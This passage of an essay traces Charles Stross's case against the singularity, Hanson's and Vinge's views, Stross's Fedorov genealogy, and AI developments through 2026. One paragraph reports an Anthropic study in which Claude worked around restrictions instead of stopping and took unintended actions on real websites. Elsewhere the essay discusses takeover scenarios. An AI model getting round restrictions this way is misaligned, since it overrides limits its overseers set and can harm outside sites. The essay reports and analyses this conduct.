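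Stross concludes from this that there will be no hard takeoff, no slow takeoff, and no "AI-mediated exponential outburst". People will get "increasingly solicitous machines", with the intelligence of "the serving hand rather than the commanding brain", and will be in danger only if they harbour self-destructive impulses. This conclusion is much stronger than his premises support, because he has argued only that one path is unlikely, yet he rules out all of them.

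Stross spends less time on uploading. In 1999 he had questioned whether it was possible. He now allows that it might be, but expects a religious war over it, because a copied mind would seem to refute the immortal soul. Several religious readers told him that theologians would cope. He also borrows Hans Moravec's comparison of a human mind among native software to someone in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. Stross suspects that the body will be harder to simulate than the mind, and that our attachment to the living world will keep pulling us back to it.

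The first commenter had already objected that the argument about machines without wills would not apply to uploaded people, who would keep their human motives and might run much faster than real time. Someone, apparently Stross, replied that hardware would not keep improving for long enough, since chip features were already down to about 20 nanometres.

The simulation argument had seemed to trouble Stross in 2004, but he now suspects that anyone able to simulate their ancestors would not bother with ancestors as primitive as us. In any case, people inside a simulation could never test the idea.

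In the comments Stross sounds less certain than in the essay. "I'm not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen", he wrote, explaining that he was "deathly tired" of fans demanding to know exactly when they could upload themselves. His practical advice in the essay is also modest. He writes that it would be unwise to live on the assumption that any of this will arrive within his lifetime.

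### Hanson's different doubts

Robin Hanson, who had organised the 1998 debate on Vinge's concept, had published his own doubts about self-improving AI on the same day, and Stross linked to them. In *Stross on Singularity* (2011), Hanson called the essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument" and was not sure that Stross disagreed much with thoughtful believers. He argued that most of them would accept that designers will try to make AI helpful and leave out human failings, but that this was little help in predicting when AI will appear, how fast it will improve, how far the gains will stay in one place, or how fast the economy will then grow. On simulations, he noted that a tiny fraction of a vast number of descendants could still simulate more ancestors than had actually lived.

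The criticism is fair. Stross's premises concern what kind of machine people will build, while Vinge's forecast depends on timing and feedback.

Hanson's own objections are about those things. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a passage on the "local" explosion, in which one small team finds a powerful new AI design. Within days or months its system becomes better than the rest of the world combined at innovating or stealing, and takes over. Hanson compares this to the plot of a super-villain comic. His fifteen reasons for doubt include that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in sixty years of research, that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware, and that most advances do not come from a few geniuses. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also thought human-level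 AI was probably at least a century away and unlikely to arrive without much warning.

### The premises in late 2026

Stross's premise about demand has failed. He assumed that buyers would want narrow, helpful machines, and that these would differ from machines with broad mental abilities. But the computer he asked for, one that understands language and takes hints, has to know a great deal about the world. Companies that set out to build helpful assistants ended up building very general systems.

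J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Beyond AI*, described the economics better in a comment under Muehlhauser's post. He said that once AI started to work, money and talent would pour in and speed up the results, which would attract more money, as happened in aviation after the Wright brothers showed their machine in Paris. In 2016 he thought this cycle was already beginning. It is the reverse of Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, in which software failures hold back hardware too.

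The argument from physiology has held up no better. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists the results of a single week in late November 2026. A mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI also posted separate proofs, five hours apart, of VP versus VNP, a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory. These systems have no bodies and no primate ancestors, though they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Stross was right that developers would leave out sleep and laziness, but wrong to think this would keep human-level ability out of reach.

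Whether these systems count as human-equivalent AI depends on the definition. They surpass nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics, but that doesn't mean they have all the general mental abilities of a person. So Stross's conclusion hasn't strictly been proved wrong yet, though his reasons for it mostly have.

Stross's claim that there would be no feedback at all now looks very doubtful. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Companies give AI the job of improving AI, so it doesn't need the ambitions that Stross thought a machine must have before it would try to improve itself.

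Vinge left open in 1993 how far this feedback would go, and nobody has settled the question. Some of the people running the process think it has already gone far enough to be called a singularity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "We are now, like, in the singularity", a remark that Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) quotes in order to reject. In *Import AI 477*, which prints a speech to the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) calls it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", because AI has begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. By November, Kahn (2026) was reporting in *Welcome to the singularity* that Silicon Valley's leaders thought AI was driving change faster than people could keep up.

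Altman and Clark have a stake in the claim, and they use the word more loosely than Vinge did, since in 2026 people still choose most of the problems and run the companies. The work on the Riemann hypothesis, by a mathematician and a model, looks more like the human-computer teams that Vinge wanted to encourage under the name "intelligence amplification" (IA).

There are still sceptics. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the economist John Quiggin puts superhuman AI twenty years away, "like fusion power". However, the article republishes a review he wrote in 2005, which could not take account of later developments in AI.

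The serving hand has held up very well as a description of AI products, since companies sell assistants that adapt to their users and carry out their instructions, but it has not held up as a safety argument. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

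These incidents don't show a machine rebelling. An agent without a will of its own can cause the same trouble by pursuing its task too persistently. Stross allowed for accidents, but he treated the lack of a competing self as nearly enough to make a machine safe. Vinge's prisoner, who talks or tricks his way out of confinement, doesn't fit well either, because he wants to be free.

Some of the essay's claims remain untested. No government has stopped a leading laboratory on the ground that its programs might be conscious, but nobody has established that any of them are, so the ethical barrier has not been tested in the case Stross had in mind. Nobody has uploaded a human mind. No system has jumped from human level to vastly superhuman within weeks, which is consistent with his rejection of a hard takeoff, but that claim can't be fully tested until a system reaches human level in all areas.

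Hanson's record is uneven too. His estimate of a century or more now looks far too long. But his doubts about a local explosion have held up well, since no small team has left the rest of the world behind. Two rival companies posted proofs of the same conjecture within five hours of each other, which is what he would have expected.

Vinge was right that people would build such machines because they had strong reasons to, which was the claim Stross disputed most directly. Vinge's dates are harder to judge. The 2023 date in the abstract of his 1993 essay has passed without the human era ending, but the wider window in the body of the essay runs until 2030.

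Vinge's limit is still within reach on current forecasts. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg provisionally puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Both forecasts are for roughly human-level systems, but Vinge's event requires superhuman ones. If Hassabis is right, AI would have between one and two years to get from human-level to superhuman within Vinge's limit. That is much faster than a slow takeoff over decades, but it does not require a hard takeoff.

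## Where Stross says the idea came from, and his later judgement of Vinge, 2011 to 2026

About a week after his 2011 essay against the singularity, Stross published a history of the idea, "Federov's Rapture", about Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian. In the opening, which the LessWrong user jfm (2011) quotes in *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, Stross describes Fedorov's writings as "one of the taproots of Extropian thought".

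Futurismic's *Singularity linkage* reproduces the central passages. Fedorov was appalled at how little people loved one another. He reasoned that loved ones, unlike colleagues or fellow citizens, cannot be replaced, and that remembering dead relatives is not the same as having them. Anyone who truly loves their ancestors must therefore want to literally raise them from the dead. Stross adds that Fedorov believed evolution was leading humanity towards perfection and saw death as the clearest sign of how far it still had to go. A struggle against death would give everyone a common enemy. Victory would mean immortality for the living and resurrection for the dead, which would overcrowd the Earth and force people to settle the oceans and space.

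Stross ended by asking whether transhumanism is a "rationalist progressive secular theory" or an odd offshoot of Russian Orthodoxy, a question Boing Boing (2011) reprinted. He also asked whether the answer should affect anyone's view of transhumanism's validity, and left readers to decide.

### The talks of 2017 and 2023

Six years later he answered the first question himself. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, a keynote speech to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross (2017) called transhumanism "a warmed-over Christian heresy". He posted the text the following month. He said that most transhumanists are vehement atheists, but they can't escape the history of the civilisation that produced them. He argued that anyone who treats the AI singularity as a story, and counts the places where a miracle has to happen, will see that transhumanists have reinvented Christianity.

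He traced the movement to Russian cosmism, the philosophy associated with Fedorov, through Fedorov's disciple Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the rocket equation. He also thought Roko's Basilisk resembled Presbyterianism at its nastiest. The Basilisk is a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it.

Stross then dropped the singularity as an explanation of the present and offered corporations instead, as "very old, very slow AIs" that pursue revenue whatever else they are supposed to be doing. He expected computing to produce "self-optimizing tools that defy human comprehension", which would be no more like human intelligence than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull. The comparison weakens his argument, because a 737 outflies any seagull, and tools that improve themselves until nobody understands them are close to what Vinge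 had predicted.

In November 2023 Stross gave a talk in Stuttgart called "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus". The title comes from a joke about a company that proudly builds a horror that a novelist invented as a warning. Werdmuller (2023), in *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus*, quotes Stross's apology for his own part in "the silicon valley oligarchy's rise to power". Stross complained that very rich men had treated the science fiction they read as teenagers as a plan. In a long extract in *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), he applies this complaint to the AI safety summit that the British government had just held at Bletchley Park, saying that its "whole panicky agenda" seemed to come from stories by popular entertainers like himself.

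That is a poor account of where the worry came from. I. J. Good was a statistician and Hans Moravec was a roboticist. Vinge did write fiction, but he presented his argument at a NASA symposium. The incidents that Anthropic reported in October 2026 did not come from novels either.

In the 2023 talk, Stross also uses the acronym TESCREAL, which the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for a group of overlapping beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily now. In Turn and Work's *…ever wonder why the 21st century feels like we’re living…*, Stross says it posits a destiny for humanity, "which of necessity makes it a secular religion". This criterion is broad, since it would also make much of nineteenth-century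 nationalism a religion.

### Where Vinge comes in the line

Stross leaves Vinge out of most of these accounts. When he discusses the singularity in the 2017 talk, he names Ray Kurzweil as its promoter, and he does not mention Vinge in the article he wrote on the same theme a month after his Stuttgart talk.

Stross had given Vinge a place in the idea's history in two earlier conversations. In September 2012 he and Cory Doctorow discussed their joint novel *The Rapture of the Nerds* with readers on the WELL. One participant suggested that the singularity's official start was a piece by Moravec and the novelist Frederik Pohl in *Omni* in November 1993. Stross replied that "Vinge published first", in March of that year, and had described the idea informally in *Marooned in Realtime* in 1986. (He did not mention Vinge's earlier *Omni* column of January 1983.) He added that anyone looking for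 the roots of singularity fiction should not ignore Olaf Stapledon, the British author of vast future histories in the 1930s.

Stross gave his fullest account in a public interview in Washington, some time after Scotland's independence referendum of September 2014. According to The Space Review's *The rapture of the wonks*, he said the idea began with Vinge in the early 1990s, as a claim that scientists would create superhuman AI and that nobody could predict the world beyond that point. He said it then "got contaminated with a bunch of other stuff" from Kurzweil, Moravec and others, who made dubious assumptions about how AI would develop. For some people, in his view, it had become a secular religion in which "first we get AI, then the AI turns us into AIs", and everyone ascends to heaven.

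Stross traces transhumanism to a Russian theologian, but he also says that Vinge, a science fiction writer, had a fairly austere idea that other people turned into a faith. These accounts are compatible if the religious element came from uploading and immortality rather than from Vinge's idea, which is probably the most charitable way to read Stross. This reading also fits Vinge's essay, which doesn't promise salvation and lists human extinction among the possible outcomes.

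Moravec fits the second history badly, though, because he had helped to shape the idea he supposedly contaminated later. He was discussing it with Vinge in 1982, his book *Mind Children* came out in 1988, and Vinge used his hardware estimates in 1993. In 2012 Stross himself had recommended *Mind Children* to a reader who couldn't see how a singularity might happen, calling it the best discussion of the subject.

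### Did anyone read Fedorov?

To show that later writers drew on Fedorov, Stross would need to name some who had read him or had picked up his ideas from someone who had. He traces Fedorov's influence through Tsiolkovsky to spaceflight, but does not show how Fedorov's ideas reached the Extropians. In the 2017 talk, he moves from Tsiolkovsky to "today's transhumanists" without naming one who had read either man.

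In Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction…* (December 2023), Stross later wrote that cosmism reached TESCREAL through science fiction, where it is "pervasive", and cited space colonisation, immortality, superhumans, mind uploading and the singularity. But these are themes that cosmists and science fiction writers share. Writers could have reached any of them without Fedorov, and most are obvious things to wish for. The C in TESCREAL doesn't establish a link to Fedorov either, because Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines cosmism, as the acronym uses it, as a near-synonym of extropianism.

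In The WELL's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), Stross says he slowly came to the uneasy realisation that transhumanism had the same structure as millenarian Christianity, which expects the imminent end of the present world. Only then did he go "digging" and find Fedorov, and with him what he took to be transhumanism's actual Christian roots. Stross had been on the Extropians list, so he is a good witness to what its members talked about. The interests he recalled in a 2025 interview with the news agency AFP were self-improving AI, the singularity, cryonics and space colonisation, with a strong libertarian bent, and did not include Russian theology.

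The dates don't support Stross much either. Gwern's *'transhumanism' directory* lists an English edition of Fedorov's main work from 1990, seven years after Vinge's column. Vinge might still have met the ideas second-hand, but that would need evidence.

A reply to Stross in The New Atlantis shows how easy it is to find such similarities. Its author doubted there was any discernible influence, and found similar attitudes in Joris-Karl Huysmans's 1884 novel *À rebours*, whose hero believes that nature has had her day and artifice must replace her. The author would have been surprised if the novel had influenced any leading transhumanist. Gebru and Torres trace the same set of beliefs, TESCREAL, to a quite different source, Anglo-American eugenics.

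Stross does establish a striking likeness to Fedorov's programme, and it is closest in his own fiction. In *Accelerando*, the resimulated dead need somewhere in space to live. Vinge's 1993 argument doesn't involve resurrection, and it would hold even if everyone stayed on Earth and died at the usual age.

### Does the ancestry matter?

Most of the LessWrong readers who discussed Stross's post thought it would make no difference even if he could fill the gap. One asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was. Another, Normal_Anomaly, pointed out that Fedorov's religion matters only if modern transhumanists share some false belief of his, and that counting transhumanism itself as the false belief would be circular.

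This seems right, but the origin of a belief can still matter when nothing else supports it. If people expect a singularity only because they learned from their culture to expect a Second Coming, their confidence is not evidence that one is coming. That would be a reason to look at the arguments and ignore how many people believe it. Vinge gave arguments about hardware, competition and minds that design better minds, and their quality doesn't depend on what Fedorov thought about the dead.

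The religious comparison is more useful as a warning about wishful thinking. During the 2012 discussion, a reader quoted Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, as observing that people who predict a very utopian future always expect it before they die. Vinge's prediction partly fits this pattern, because he was about 60 at the start of his 2005 to 2030 window and would have been about 85 at its end, but he was not predicting a utopia.

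Stross's remark about miracles is a better argument than his account of where the idea came from. The remark means that the forecast includes steps nobody has explained, such as the runaway that Vinge did not model. This objection doesn't depend on theology, and engineers can answer it by supplying the missing steps. By 2026 they had supplied more of them than Stross expected.

### Farrell's fork

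The political scientist Henry Farrell gives Vinge a much larger role. In his newsletter Programmable Mutter, some weeks after Vinge's death, he repeated an argument he had made in *The Economist* that both sides of Silicon Valley's main dispute about AI go back to the 1993 essay. One side fears that uncontrollable AI will crush human civilisation, while the other expects humans augmented by AI to flourish and spread through the cosmos. Farrell calls this choice "Vinge's Fork".

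Vinge's essay supports Stross, because it describes both runaway machines and humans with amplified intelligence. The fear of runaway machines can also be traced through the Extropians mailing list, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became a leading voice for that fear, was arguing with Stross in 2004.

In the newsletter, though, Farrell also looks for an older source of the fork. Since the Industrial Revolution, he argues, people have lived among huge systems they made and have wondered whether they can understand them. In one tradition, which he takes from the philosopher Giambattista Vico, people can understand what people have made, while in the other, which he takes from Kafka, the system is beyond understanding. Farrell thinks AI rationalists belong to the first tradition, because they assume that a superhuman mind would still reason its way to goals that people could understand. He traces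 "effective accelerationism", the movement to speed technology up, to the philosopher Nick Land, who celebrated capitalism as an inhuman force that nobody could grasp or stop.

This complicates the fork, because if the accelerationists got their outlook from Land, Vinge is at most one of their influences. Farrell says as much when he calls our imagined future "only superficially" the one Vinge made. Farrell's links to Vico and Kafka are based on resemblance, as are Stross's to Fedorov, but Farrell offers his mainly as a way of understanding metaphors.

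Farrell and Stross end up with similar views. Farrell thinks AI systems have no will and are unlikely to acquire one soon, and he compares them to markets and bureaucracies, which people never fully understand but can play off against each other. Stross said in Washington that he worried less about AI enslaving people than about its being used "to take away our agency". One reader of Farrell's newsletter objected to the "nerd rapture" interpretation. He thought Vinge was trying to describe a break in what it is like to be a self, so deep that people on either side could not communicate across it. That reading is closer to what Vinge wrote than anything in Stross's account of the idea's origins.

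### Vinge's death and Stross's opinion of him

Vinge died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, aged 79. Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) credited him with introducing the singularity and writing gripping hard science fiction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vernor Vinge* (2024) called him the "prophet of the Singularity" and praised the early vision of cyberspace in *True Names*. In Flogging Babel's *Vernor Vinge Has Left The Galaxy* (2024), the novelist Michael Swanwick ranked him among the field's best "idea people", citing inventions that ranged from a galaxy with variable limits on intelligence to city buses that detect new diseases. A friend and collaborator titled a tribute on Brad Ideas *Vernor Vinge, the greatest SF writer, 1944-2024*.

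According to Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), Vinge correctly predicted widespread wireless broadband and hackers tracking people through their devices in *Rainbows End*, his 2006 novel set in 2025. The tribute noted that two other predictions, ubiquitous augmented-reality goggles and a cure for Alzheimer's, had not yet arrived. Farrell was less enthusiastic about Vinge's fiction, and thought two of the novels very good and the rest anything from "just fine" to "yikes!"

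Stross's most direct later comment on Vinge is a Mastodon post, archived by July 2024. Writing as cstross, he complained that someone, identified only as "he", had not even caught up with Vinge's 1993 paper, "which the current crop of starry-eyed singularitarians seem not to have read". Stross had argued in 2011 that the paper's forecast was unlikely, but in the post he linked to it and still treated it as the version of the idea worth reading.

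Stross respects Vinge as a thinker and reserves his scorn for those who came after him. He told AFP that Kurzweil had "strip-mined" the Extropians' conversations for his books, and that TESCREAL is what happens when bright, technically minded former Christians "reinvent religion". He mentioned Vinge in neither complaint. Stross, who called himself "a skeptic, not a hater", has conceded nothing to Vinge or anyone else on the forecast itself, though he told the WELL in 2012 that it would be "kind of cool" if everyone did get uploaded to AI heaven tomorrow.

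He has said less about Vinge as a novelist. In 2012 he put Vinge, Neal Stephenson, Doctorow and himself in a small group of writers whose readers care about things getting smarter, while the traditional audience wants them to go faster. He didn't say how good Vinge's books are. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (December 2025), he credited Iain Banks and Bruce Sterling with revolutionising space opera and didn't mention Vinge. The omission is weak evidence of his opinion of Vinge, because the question was about British writers and his answer was about the 1980s, before *A Fire Upon the Deep* came out in 1992.

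In the same interview he repeated that science fiction writers are not in the business of prediction and sometimes "hit the target by accident". He thought *Rule 34*, in which a non-sentient AI meddles in human relationships, came close to describing the present. Earlier that year he had asked in an interview with AFP, "What if there is not a singularity but everybody believes in it?" He told AFP he was writing about humanity's far descendants, who fight holy wars over who will set the rules in a heaven for uploaded minds that nobody has built.
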